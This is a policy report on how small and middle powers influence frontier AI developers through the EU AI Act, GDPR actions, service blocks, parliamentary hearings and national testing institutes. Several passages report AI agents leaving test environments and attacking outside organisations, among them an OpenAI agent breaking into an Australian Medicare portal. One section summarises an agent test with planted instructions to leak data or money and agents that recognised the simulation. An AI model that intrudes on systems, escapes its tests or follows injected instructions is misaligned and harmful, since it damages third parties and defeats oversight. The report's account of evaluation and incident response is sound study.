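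### The Commission's powers and their first use

The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the powers to request technical documentation, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate a model before its release and restrict access to the market. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

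Keeping a model off the European market would be level 2 influence. An order to reduce a risk could reach level 4 if the developer complied by retraining the model or changing its tests.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. In one set, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training content. In each request, the Office must warn the company that it can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself.

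During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and attacked outside organisations. On 11 September, a European Commission spokesman said that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

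The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen also said that the developers did not always know what their agents were doing. Even the EU, with a legal reporting duty and a large market, had trouble finding out what had happened.

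In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported from unnamed sources that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. A formal case might depend on whether the Act's research exemption covers the incidents, because they occurred during the companies' internal testing. There is no public record so far of the Commission fining a developer over a general-purpose model, ordering changes to such a model or removing one from the market.

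### Leicht's case against regulating development from outside

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht addresses campaigners who hope that countries without frontier developers can make American and Chinese companies build AI more safely. He argues that this effort barely works and now does harm. He is criticizing attempts to gain influence at level 4, and at level 3 where a worldwide product change is a means to level 4 influence.

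Leicht accepts that, as a point of law, the EU only sets conditions for entering its market and doesn't regulate development abroad. But he argues that if the market is vital and a company cannot feasibly build a separate product for it, those conditions determine how the company develops its models. He takes the same view of divisibility as Iradukunda. If Christoph is right and only the documents differ, EU rules interfere less with American development than Leicht fears, but they also do less to make it safer.

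Leicht considers the AI Act as a whole unpopular, delayed and based on what lawmakers assumed about AI in 2023, but he concedes that its rules on general-purpose models have fewer of these faults. He calls the code's safety chapter a very effective tool for implementing those rules. He has doubts about enforcement, because he expects developers to ask the US government for help and use their own economic weight to escape any requirement as soon as it becomes a real burden. He also doubts that the EU has gained much transparency beyond what California's Senate Bill 53 provides, given the effort involved.

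His historical explanation is that foreign regulation works best when few politicians are watching. Mid-level officials can agree on technical rules, and companies build compliance systems that later become hard to abandon. The GDPR benefited from this. AI is now a prominent political issue, and Washington closely monitors who regulates its technology companies, so opposition starts before a new rule can become established.

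The claim that such rules backfire is about political reputation. Leicht argues that opponents in the United States can dismiss safety proposals as European imports, and that campaigners who openly say they want to constrain America from abroad have made treaties harder to reach. Leicht also argues that these campaigners ask smaller countries to use scarce bargaining power for the benefit of the whole world, which leaves them with less influence over matters closer to home. Leicht would rather see campaigners help these countries defend themselves against criminals who use AI, keep their economies from falling behind and develop national AI strategies. That work belongs mostly to level 1.

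### Replies to Leicht

Leicht published his essay before the Commission's powers took effect. The model rules were not among those the EU postponed in 2026, and the Commission used its powers within a month. This answers the complaint about delay, but it doesn't test his main prediction, because a large developer can easily answer the Commission's questions. A recall, or an order to retrain a model, would show whether the Commission persists when compliance becomes expensive and the US government objects. Bloomberg reports that even formal proceedings could increase tensions with the United States.

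Supporters of the code expected more from it. In the week it was published, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that its concrete standards would probably move frontier companies towards safer practices, which is a level 4 claim. Anthropic's watermark is better evidence against the view that outside rules have lost their influence, since it changed a product worldwide in 2026, when AI was already politically prominent. But it only labels text, so it doesn't show that the EU can make a company give up a dangerous capability.

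The evidence for backfire is also thin. Leicht describes how safety proposals have become associated with Europe in American politics, but he doesn't show that any proposal failed because of that association. Slaughter and May report that the United States recently set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the federal government early access to frontier models, and that prominent industry figures want an international body to test models before release. The idea of outside testing has evidently survived in the United States, though Leicht could say that the federal scheme was acceptable because it is American and voluntary.

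CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a think-tank report that received support or input from Amazon and Microsoft among others, agrees with Leicht that middle powers are structurally constrained. It recommends that the EU build a common approach with them and use competition law to make the AI market less concentrated. CERRE also thinks frontier models might become interchangeable goods with many suppliers. A company's threat to leave a small country would then be much weaker, because another company could serve its customers.

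Hacker and colleagues made a different case in 2024, before Leicht's essay. They argue that even small "deployer states", where businesses adapt and use foreign models, keep real power over those businesses. A bank or software firm that deploys a model is subject to the local courts, so the state can punish it without foreign help. Such firms are also numerous and compete with each other, so they have less power to resist a regulator than a few technology giants would, and those that obey the law have a reason to report rivals that do not. This is influence at level 1, and at level 2 where local firms change the products they sell.

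This argument is mostly consistent with Leicht's, since in both, the best opportunities are in deployment. Hacker and colleagues' argument is weaker where the developer sells its own chatbot directly to the public, because no local firm then stands between the regulator and the foreign company. A very small country may also have only two or three firms in a given trade, too few for the competition it relies on.

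Hacker and colleagues still see a role for rules on developers. Local firms may support such rules because they would benefit from safer models and from sharing liability with the developers. Hacker and colleagues accept that only a handful of jurisdictions can enforce digital law abroad by themselves, and they advise the rest to form coalitions in international standards bodies. The AI Act gives such standards legal weight, because a company that follows a recognised standard can be presumed to comply with the Act. Many of these bodies give each national member one vote, so a country of five million can have the same voting power as one of eighty million.

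A small country's influence through standards could reach level 4 if the standards specified how developers test their models. A large market would still have to make companies follow them, and the small country would need engineers who could spend years on the drafting before any vote.

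## What happened when regulators and parliaments confronted AI developers?

A European data-protection authority can in effect stop a chatbot by using the GDPR to forbid the processing of personal data, because the chatbot cannot answer people without it. Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power against ChatGPT in March 2023. Italy is a large country with no frontier developer, but the authorities of small EU states formally have the same power.

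### Italy and ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without an establishment in the EU, so no single European authority was in charge of it. On 20 March 2023 a data breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, imposed an "immediate temporary limitation" on the chatbot, which Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) calls an unprecedented step.

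ChatGPT returned to Italy after OpenAI addressed the Garante's objections. One change concerned users' right to refuse consent to training on their personal data, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Italy Fines OpenAI over ChatGPT Privacy Rules Breach*. This is good evidence of level 2 influence (on the product offered in the country), because the interruption affected only Italy and ended when the company made changes.

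In a decision dated 2 November 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed users. OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period, which implies revenue of a little over €750,000. Leaving Italy would not have cancelled the fine, because it was for past conduct. OpenAI challenged the decision in court.

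*Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) reports that the Court of Rome suspended the Garante's decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The annulment covered both the fine and the media campaign. The court held that Italy had lost the right to judge the case when OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, according to Rijo's *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. The breach and the emergency order came before OpenAI had such an establishment, but the Garante's final decision came after. The court did not find that OpenAI had obeyed the law.

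The Cross-Border Data Forum describes the fine as the only final GDPR enforcement action Europe had taken on generative AI. The temporary order of 2023 therefore achieved more than the formal proceedings that followed.

### DeepSeek disputes jurisdiction

In January 2025, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, sent questions to the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, a chatbot that millions of people had downloaded within days of its launch. The companies answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the answer entirely unsatisfactory. On 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation (Garante, 2025).

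Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* explains that the Garante's order against DeepSeek rested on Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets an authority limit or ban data processing. The GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it, but it is harder to enforce against a company with no local office or assets. The Garante also asked the Italian government to block the app, according to Silicon UK's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek Over Data Concerns*. That request moved the burden from the developer to parties that Italian authorities can reach, such as internet providers and app stores.

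The Garante reported no concession from DeepSeek when it announced the order. A block could remove the chatbot from the Italian market, which is a level 2 result, but it would not affect how the company trains its models. It also would not stop Italians from using the models in other ways, because DeepSeek publishes the weights and other firms can run them. The contrast with 2023 suggests that the Garante's order against ChatGPT worked largely because OpenAI wanted to stay in Italy and was willing to negotiate.

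### Why Ireland can regulate Grok and Meta

Ireland has a little over five million people, and its Data Protection Commission is the lead European regulator for Apple, Google, Meta, X and OpenAI. It has this role because EU law gives the lead to the country where a company has its main establishment, and these companies chose to put their European headquarters in Ireland. In the Rome judgment, Italy, which has more than ten times Ireland's population, lost its case against OpenAI because the company had set up in Ireland.

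The Data Protection Commission is also much better staffed than most small regulators. It had 295 employees at the end of 2025 and a budget of €29.12 million for the year, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Shareef estimated one to five technical staff for small island states. Since May 2018 the Commission has issued €4.04 billion in fines, including €530 million against TikTok in 2025 for sending European users' data to China. It needed other EU regulators to agree to that decision, because a lead authority cannot settle a cross-border case alone.

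**X and Grok.** In 2024 X was using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the AI model behind its platform's chatbot. After long discussions with X, Ireland's Data Protection Commission applied to the High Court under Section 134 of the country's Data Protection Act, which allows it to seek an urgent order to suspend, restrict or prohibit data processing. No lead authority in Europe had taken such action before. On 8 August, X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). The judge noted that X had introduced protective measures months after the processing began, and not for all users at once.

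The case ended on 4 September, when X agreed to observe the terms permanently. The Data Protection Commission (2024) announced no fine and no requirement that X retrain any model already trained on the posts. The terms covered less than three months of data. The case did not settle whether X could lawfully train on Europeans' public posts, and the Commission began a formal inquiry into that question in April 2025.

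The result is hard to place on the scale of influence. It belongs to level 4 because it affected what data X could use to train its models, but it concerned only one batch of posts from one region. "Narrow level 4" is a fair description, but it does not imply that Ireland made the model safer, as there is no evidence that Grok behaves differently as a result.

In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The Commission raised concerns without going to court, and in June Meta said it would pause. In September the Commission asked the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities sit together, for a common opinion on AI training, which the Board issued in December. Meta then revised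 its plans and scheduled training to start on 27 May 2025, about eleven months after the pause.

In the meantime, Meta had made several changes, listed in the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). It gave users clearer notices, more time and an easier objection form that worked inside the apps. It also updated its measures for removing identifying details and for filtering the training data and the model's output. The Commission required Meta to report by that October on how well the safeguards worked.

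The notices and forms are level 2 changes for European users. The data filtering affects training, so it is another narrow case of level 4. Both were a joint achievement, because the other European authorities commented on Meta's proposals and the Board supplied the common criteria. Meta started training later and with more safeguards than it would have if no European authority had objected, but it still used the posts of everyone who had not objected or made their posts private.

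Malta is subject to the same law but does not host Meta's European headquarters. Maltese users got the protections that Ireland had negotiated, and the visible role of Malta's data-protection authority was to explain them. It directed users to Meta's objection forms and warned that an objection made after May 2025 would protect only future data, because nobody could withdraw data the model had already learned from (IDPC's *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training*).

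**AI agents.** The Commission's latest interventions came earlier in the process. In late October 2026, X's agent Grok Bot began collecting data about third parties for training, such as holiday photographs they had sent to a friend who used the agent. X stopped using this data after the Commission asked it to, according to UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data*, which cites Politico Europe.

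On 4 December the Data Protection Commission announced that several companies had promised to drop plans to train models on private messages that their agents or similar tools could read. If the promises hold, this is a clearer change to training than the 2024 undertaking, because it excludes a whole category of data before the companies have used it. The account comes only from the regulator, whose *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) does not name the companies or specify whether the promises also protect people outside Europe.

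Ireland's leverage over these companies comes from the EU market and the companies' choice to base themselves there. If they had chosen Luxembourg, its regulator would have the same legal powers. But Ireland's Data Protection Commission decides how to use that leverage. It made an urgent court application against X and negotiated with Meta. It stated that it had "not approved, or found compliant" LinkedIn's AI training, yet considered further action unnecessary for the time being because LinkedIn had added safeguards. Another regulator might have insisted on more. A lead authority that is much stricter than its neighbours may risk losing companies, because they can choose where in the EU to settle.

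### The Grok blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia

From December 2025, Grok users could edit uploaded photographs, and many used this to "undress" people without their consent. *Irland eröffnet Datenschutz-Untersuchung gegen Musks X* (Süddeutsche Zeitung, 2026) reports estimates that Grok produced between 1.8 and 3 million sexualised images of women and apparent minors within a few days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over such images in January 2026. Neither country is small, with more than 280 million people in Indonesia and about 35 million in Malaysia, but neither has a frontier developer or belongs to a bloc with powers like the EU's.

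A block needs little cooperation from the developer, because the government restricts access to the service within its own territory. It is also quicker than a formal investigation, which has to establish what the company did and which rule it broke. The company may then challenge the investigation's decision in court, as OpenAI did in Italy. But a block removes a product's lawful uses along with the harmful ones. It also leaves the product unchanged for users in other countries, so by itself it is level 2 influence.

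X did announce restrictions that would stop the Grok account on its platform from producing such images. It would be easy to credit the two blocks, but X was under pressure from several larger or better-placed authorities at about the same time:

- Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation in January.
- The European Commission opened one on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.
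- Britain's privacy regulator followed on 3 February.
- Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry on 17 February, after several weeks of contact with X. It can fine the company up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover.

California's attorney general was also investigating, according to Mynavi News' *Xで生成AIが実在する人物から性的画像を作成・公開できる状況、アイルランド当局が調査開始* (2026), so X faced an authority in its host state as well. Public anger also gave X a reason to act.

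If Indonesia and Malaysia had done nothing, the British, European and Californian authorities would still have had reason to investigate, and X would probably still have restricted the feature. The blocks may have made X act sooner, and they showed other governments that a complete ban was possible, but neither effect is easy to prove.

The restrictions were also incomplete. Reuters found in February that the separate Grok chatbot still produced the images on request, according to The News International's *Ireland launches probe into Musk's Grok AI over sexualized content* (2026). Even the combined pressure had not yet fixed the product everywhere, so no single regulator could claim a completed level 3 change.

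### Australia and the Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

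The Australian government learned of this months later. Officials' emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) set out in order, show where the time went:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
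| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, notices the email almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

OpenAI thus waited at least 29 days after recording the incident, and the government took another nine to inform its own senior offices.

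On 6 October, an Australian parliamentary committee on AI, with twelve members from both houses, questioned OpenAI in Sydney. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the committee, like other parliamentary committees, could not force a witness who stayed abroad to appear. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer.

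Kwon apologised and admitted that OpenAI should have informed those affected much sooner. He said it had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. This matters for any country that plans to rely on companies to report their own failures, because a reporting duty would help only if the developer knew about the incident and the authority could find out if the developer failed to report it.

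OpenAI committed to notifying affected organisations at once, even with incomplete information, and to updating them regularly. It was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would set up an Australian taskforce on the risks of more capable AI. Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training tests, with an alarm for unauthorised internet contact. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this monitoring had allowed the company to warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

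The timing of the new monitoring suggests that it had a wider cause than Australian pressure. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI found the Australian breaches while reviewing its training incidents after that attack. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review. It therefore had strong reasons to monitor its training more closely even if no Australian politician had complained. If Australia did cause the monitoring, it reached level 4, because the monitoring covers how OpenAI trains models for every market.

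Australian pressure is a more plausible cause of the faster notification. The prime minister had publicly criticised the delay, and Kwon described the new practice as a lesson from this case. New South Wales then received a warning in two days instead of twelve weeks. That warning came the week before the hearing, so the committee's questions could not have caused it, but the government's public criticism and the prospect of the hearing may have. Other victims of OpenAI's agents had the same complaint and probably contributed too.

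The inquiry's most certain contribution is the public record. Legislators in other countries can now cite a senior OpenAI executive's admission that the response was "not good enough" and his statement that the company would support mandatory reporting. A senator's request also led the government to table almost 100 pages of messages on 23 November, which showed slow handling in Canberra as well as OpenAI's delay. By December the government had set up a taskforce and a rapid review and was planning AI safety legislation for 2027. That law could make the company's notification promise, which is currently voluntary, binding.

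### Comparing the cases

| Case | Power used | What changed | For whom | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | Emergency limit on data processing | Service interrupted, then changes to users' rights over training data | Users in Italy, at least | 2 |
| Italy and DeepSeek, 2025 | Limit on data processing, request for a block | No concession announced with the order | Users in Italy, if a block took effect | 2 at most |
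| Ireland and X, 2024 | Urgent court application | X gave up training on one batch of posts | Users in the EU and EEA | Narrow 4 |
| Ireland and Meta, 2024–2025 | Supervision, backed by GDPR powers | Training delayed by about eleven months, with more safeguards | Users in the EU and EEA | 2 and narrow 4 |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok, 2026 | Block on access | Service unavailable; cause of wider restrictions unclear | Users in the two countries | 2 |
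| Australia and OpenAI, 2026 | Parliamentary hearing and public criticism | Faster notification, closer monitoring of training | Affected organisations worldwide | Possibly 4, with several causes |

The authorities got the most from companies that wanted something from them. OpenAI wanted to return to Italy, Meta wanted to use European posts without a legal fight, and in Australia OpenAI had a reputation to repair. DeepSeek's owners denied that they were in Italy, so the Garante had little leverage. Early or temporary measures also achieved more than final penalties. A company that has not yet launched a product or started a training run can easily change its plans, while a fine for past conduct gives it good reason to litigate.

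None of these cases shows a regulator making a developer remove a dangerous capability from a model. The successes involved personal data, access to a service and notice of incidents, which existing law or ordinary politics already covered. The Australian monitoring comes closest to a safety measure applied to the model itself, but its cause is also one of the hardest to establish.

### The cases that do not make the news

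These cases are not a fair sample of what regulators attempt. Newspapers report bans and executives' apologies, but they seldom report that a company ignored a letter from a small country's privacy office. If most such letters get no answer, the record of public confrontations makes regulators look more powerful than they are. DeepSeek's refusal became known because a large authority published it.

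Successes that involve no public dispute also go unnoticed. Ireland's Data Protection Commission discussed roughly 180 AI products and services with companies between 2021 and 2025, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. Only a few of these led to public disputes. The rest were handled through a voluntary process, which the Commission compares to a regulatory sandbox, in which it comments on a product before the company launches it in Europe. The Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) presents this as a way to influence design early. That is plausible, and Meta's changes fit the description, but the Commission is assessing its own work. Outsiders could estimate the success rate if they had a list of every recommendation, with the company's response and the countries where it applied.

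The cases also leave out the countries with the fewest advantages. Ireland is the only small state among them that led a confrontation, and it could use EU law and had the companies' headquarters on its territory. Indonesia, Malaysia and Australia are outside the EU but have far more people than a small state. These cases therefore don't show what would happen if a country like Barbados ordered a developer to change a chatbot. X's undertaking also protected citizens of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which are small states outside the EU, but only because these countries belong to the European Economic Area and Ireland had gone to court.

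## Can a small country test frontier models, and does testing give it influence?

A government can ask a developer to remove a dangerous capability only if somebody has found it. Researchers look for such capabilities through evaluations, in which they give a model questions or tasks, such as attacking a simulated computer network, and assess what it does. Singapore, a small state, has an AI safety institute that does this work. Small countries can therefore test advanced models, but what they can learn and change depends on resources that others often control.

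### What a testing body needs

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for independent evaluation. Evaluators must be free to choose their methods and publish their findings, be able to run and repeat the tests, and have enough continuity to keep testing as new models appear.

| What the body needs | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Specialist staff | The government that hires them, in competition with better-paying companies |
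| Computing | The body itself if it owns the chips; otherwise a cloud company, funder or partner institute |
| Access to the model | The developer, unless it has published the weights |
| Test tasks and scoring tools | Whoever wrote them, often an institute or university in another country |
| Funding over several years | The government |
| Freedom to publish | Mostly the government for a public product; the developer's contract for an unreleased model |

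Computing power is not always the main obstacle. Among the twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues examined, a South African university team used its own computers and some paid cloud services, without outside funding. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of processor time for a speech-recognition study. Both projects had narrow aims, and testing a frontier model's hacking skills would take far more computing power. Other teams relied on free credits from developers or cloud companies. These teams could design a test and publish the result, but they couldn't count on having the credits to repeat it with the next model.

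An institute can buy access to a public product and test it without special permission. It usually sees only the model's inputs and outputs, and the developer can close its account. The results also arrive after the developer has decided to release the model. If the developer has published the weights, the institute can run the model itself and study its internal workings.

An institute needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model, but the test may let it influence the release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a cycle in which evaluators test a model, the developer fixes problems and the evaluators test again before the developer decides whether to release it. This is the most direct way for testing to have influence at level 4 (how developers train, test and release models). Testing a public product more often helps at level 1, for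 example when a ministry decides not to use the product.

### Singapore and the international network

Singapore's institute belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The other members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Singapore is the only member with ten million people or fewer. Estonia and Ireland take part only through the EU, and China is not a member.

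The group started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, when members decided to concentrate on the science of measurement, as the British government reported in DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. By October 2026 it had published three joint tests:

| Joint test | Leaders | Models | What the institutes tested | One result |
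|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | Much better performance in English than in Yoruba or Swahili |
| Language test, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Safety in ten languages, with over 6,000 translated prompts; also cybersecurity | Automated scoring differed from human reviewers on 18.9 percent of Japanese answers |
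| Agent test, July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Two unnamed models in the fraud and data-leak part | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity | Safe behaviour in about 46 percent of fraud and leak tasks for one model and 23 percent for the other |

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the fraud and leak part of the agent test. Each model received simulated software tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English. Some tasks were openly malicious, and a safe agent would refuse them. Others were harmless, but a file that the agent had to read contained an instruction to send away private data or money, which a safe agent would ignore. In the remaining tasks, the user had left out a detail or overlooked a risk, and a safe agent would ask for clarification or leave out the sensitive information.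 Two other AI models judged each attempt, and human annotators made their own assessments.

The AI judges disagreed with the humans in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the judge and the language. The disagreement was greatest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most risk categories. The judges also tended to be too lenient. In one task, they classed a request to transfer money from stolen accounts as harmless. An institute that relies on automated scoring when it tests in a language its staff don't speak could therefore conclude that a model is safer than it is.

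A small country can therefore contribute staff who translate tasks properly, recognise local kinds of fraud and notice when an automated judge is wrong. The network's agreed principles, listed in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, include testing across languages and cultures because safeguards may work differently in each. Still, the agent test is too small to rank languages by safety. It used a single run for each model and language, and a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks. Some agents also identified the test as a simulation, which may have changed how they behaved.

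Contributing a language doesn't give a country control over the test. Kenya, a much larger country than Singapore, wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent test. Singapore ran them on its own platform, Moonshot, and supplied the scoring instructions. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the joint tests. They could not tell whether the two countries had chosen this role or had no alternative, but Canada's case suggests that a lack of national wealth isn't the full explanation.

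Singapore, by contrast, helped lead all three exercises and ran models in each, which only the UK also did. It also wrote the annotation guide and the scoring calculator for the language test, so the other institutes worked with its definitions. A small country can therefore gain influence over how other governments test AI.

It is harder to show that this influence reaches developers. The joint tests were meant to improve methods, and Seah and colleagues do not name the models in the agent test, so nobody can use the results to press a particular company for a fix. The network's first guidance for outside evaluators, completed in 2026, is more promising. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and find out what a model can do at its best. If the evaluators who work with developers adopt it, Singapore and the other members could affect testing at level 4.

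### How much more Britain can do

Britain has nearly seventy million people, and Google DeepMind, a leading frontier developer with an American parent company, has its headquarters in London. AISI therefore gives a rough upper bound for what a small country's institute could achieve. AISI's main advantage is its access to models. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public because, according to the company, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave access to 12 partners and more than 40 other organisations. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that AISI also received access and published an evaluation of how Mythos performed in simulated cyberattacks. Anthropic offered the EU access only after talks, and most other governments received none.

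AISI's tests have also led to changes in companies' safeguards. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of their work with AISI and its American counterpart. Both companies said they had strengthened their safeguards against misuse after AISI's testers found ways around them. Anthropic said one finding had led it to restructure its safeguards, which goes further than blocking a single method of attack.

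These changes reached at least level 3 if the companies would not otherwise have found the weaknesses in time. The evidence comes from the companies, which had invited the tests and benefit from appearing cooperative. But they described particular weaknesses and repairs, which makes their accounts more convincing than a general statement of thanks. Repairing a safeguard is much cheaper than retraining a model or postponing its release, so these cases don't show that a developer would follow advice that cost more to carry out.

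A small institute probably could not copy AISI's range of work. It might do better to specialise in a language, or in a risk that matters particularly in its own country, and become good enough at it that developers want its help. France's institute has published advice for evaluators with limited resources. According to AISI's summary, the advice is to decide in advance who will use a test and which results would change their decision, then start with light tests and go deeper only if they find something.

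### Could a small country certify AI for rival powers?

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, proposes a larger role for technically capable countries between the United States and China. Tran starts from the fact that nobody fully understands how a large AI model reaches its answers. Even access to the weights may not reveal why the model produced a particular output, and different methods of explaining the same output can contradict each other. Companies and governments also have commercial and military reasons to keep details secret.

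Tran argues that trust must therefore depend more on institutions, such as auditors and certification schemes, than on understanding the model. Regulators treat medicines similarly, relying on trials and monitoring after sale even when nobody fully understands how a drug works. The United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or commitments. A third country that both consider competent and reliable could certify those capabilities and commitments, and would gain influence because both needed its judgment.

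The paper compares South Korea, Singapore and India, of which only Singapore is small. South Korea delays taking sides to keep its options open. It obtained American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying US equipment to their chip factories in China, but by mid-2025 the US government was considering withdrawing them. The waivers show that South Korea has bargaining power in the chip supply chain, which has nothing to do with certifying AI. India tries to influence what governments discuss, and used its G20 presidency in 2023 to move the AI debate towards development and inclusion.

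Singapore comes closest to the role of certifier. It cooperates with the United States, China and the EU on separate issues, and it offers audit and certification schemes that don't require companies to reveal how their models work. Industry groups have adopted its 2019 AI governance framework as a template, but that takes much less trust than relying on Singapore to inspect a rival's most advanced model.

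As far as is publicly known, neither the United States nor China has accepted a third country as certifier of a frontier model, and Tran cites no such case. Both have preferred to deal with AI risks themselves or directly with each other. Chatham House reports that the US government, in a 2026 executive order, asked developers to let its agencies test their models for 30 days before release. In May of that year, the American and Chinese governments said they would reopen their dialogue on AI safety.

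The proposal also has practical problems. A certifier would face the same technical uncertainty as the rivals. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are very informative beyond the settings of the test. Unlike a drug regulator, which can demand trial data and refuse approval, Singapore cannot make Washington or Beijing hand over a secret model. China might also doubt Singapore's neutrality, because Singapore leads tests in a network that includes the United States but not China. A third country could more realistically start by helping both sides agree on a test that each could run at home.

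Chatham House suggests a more modest use for the existing network, whose members already exchange technical information about AI risks. They could also share warnings about threats and support cross-border response teams during an AI-related cyber crisis. Chatham House also names Singapore, Switzerland and the UK as good places for private channels between governments if official talks between the United States and China stall.

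This requires less trust than certification, and the institutes are already in contact with each other. But the network was not designed for political action, and most small states are outside it. Another Chatham House paper, summarised by Schwab and colleagues, argues that meaningful global coordination will remain blocked as long as private companies hold the data on what their models can do. It predicts that coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions.

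### Who acts on the results?

Nearly all testing bodies lack the power to act on what they find, so the influence of a test depends on who else uses it. Hodes (2026), in a paper cited by Schwab and colleagues, describes one answer to this weakness, "convergence through practice". Voluntary promises gradually lead to shared tests and similar standards, until customers expect companies to meet them and market pressure partly substitutes for regulation.

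A small government can use testing most easily when it buys AI systems itself. The health ministry could ask the national institute to test a medical chatbot in the local language and buy it only if the supplier corrects any dangerous mistakes. This would be level 1 influence, or level 2 if the supplier made a special version. Publishing the results can have wider influence because regulators in larger markets may use them.

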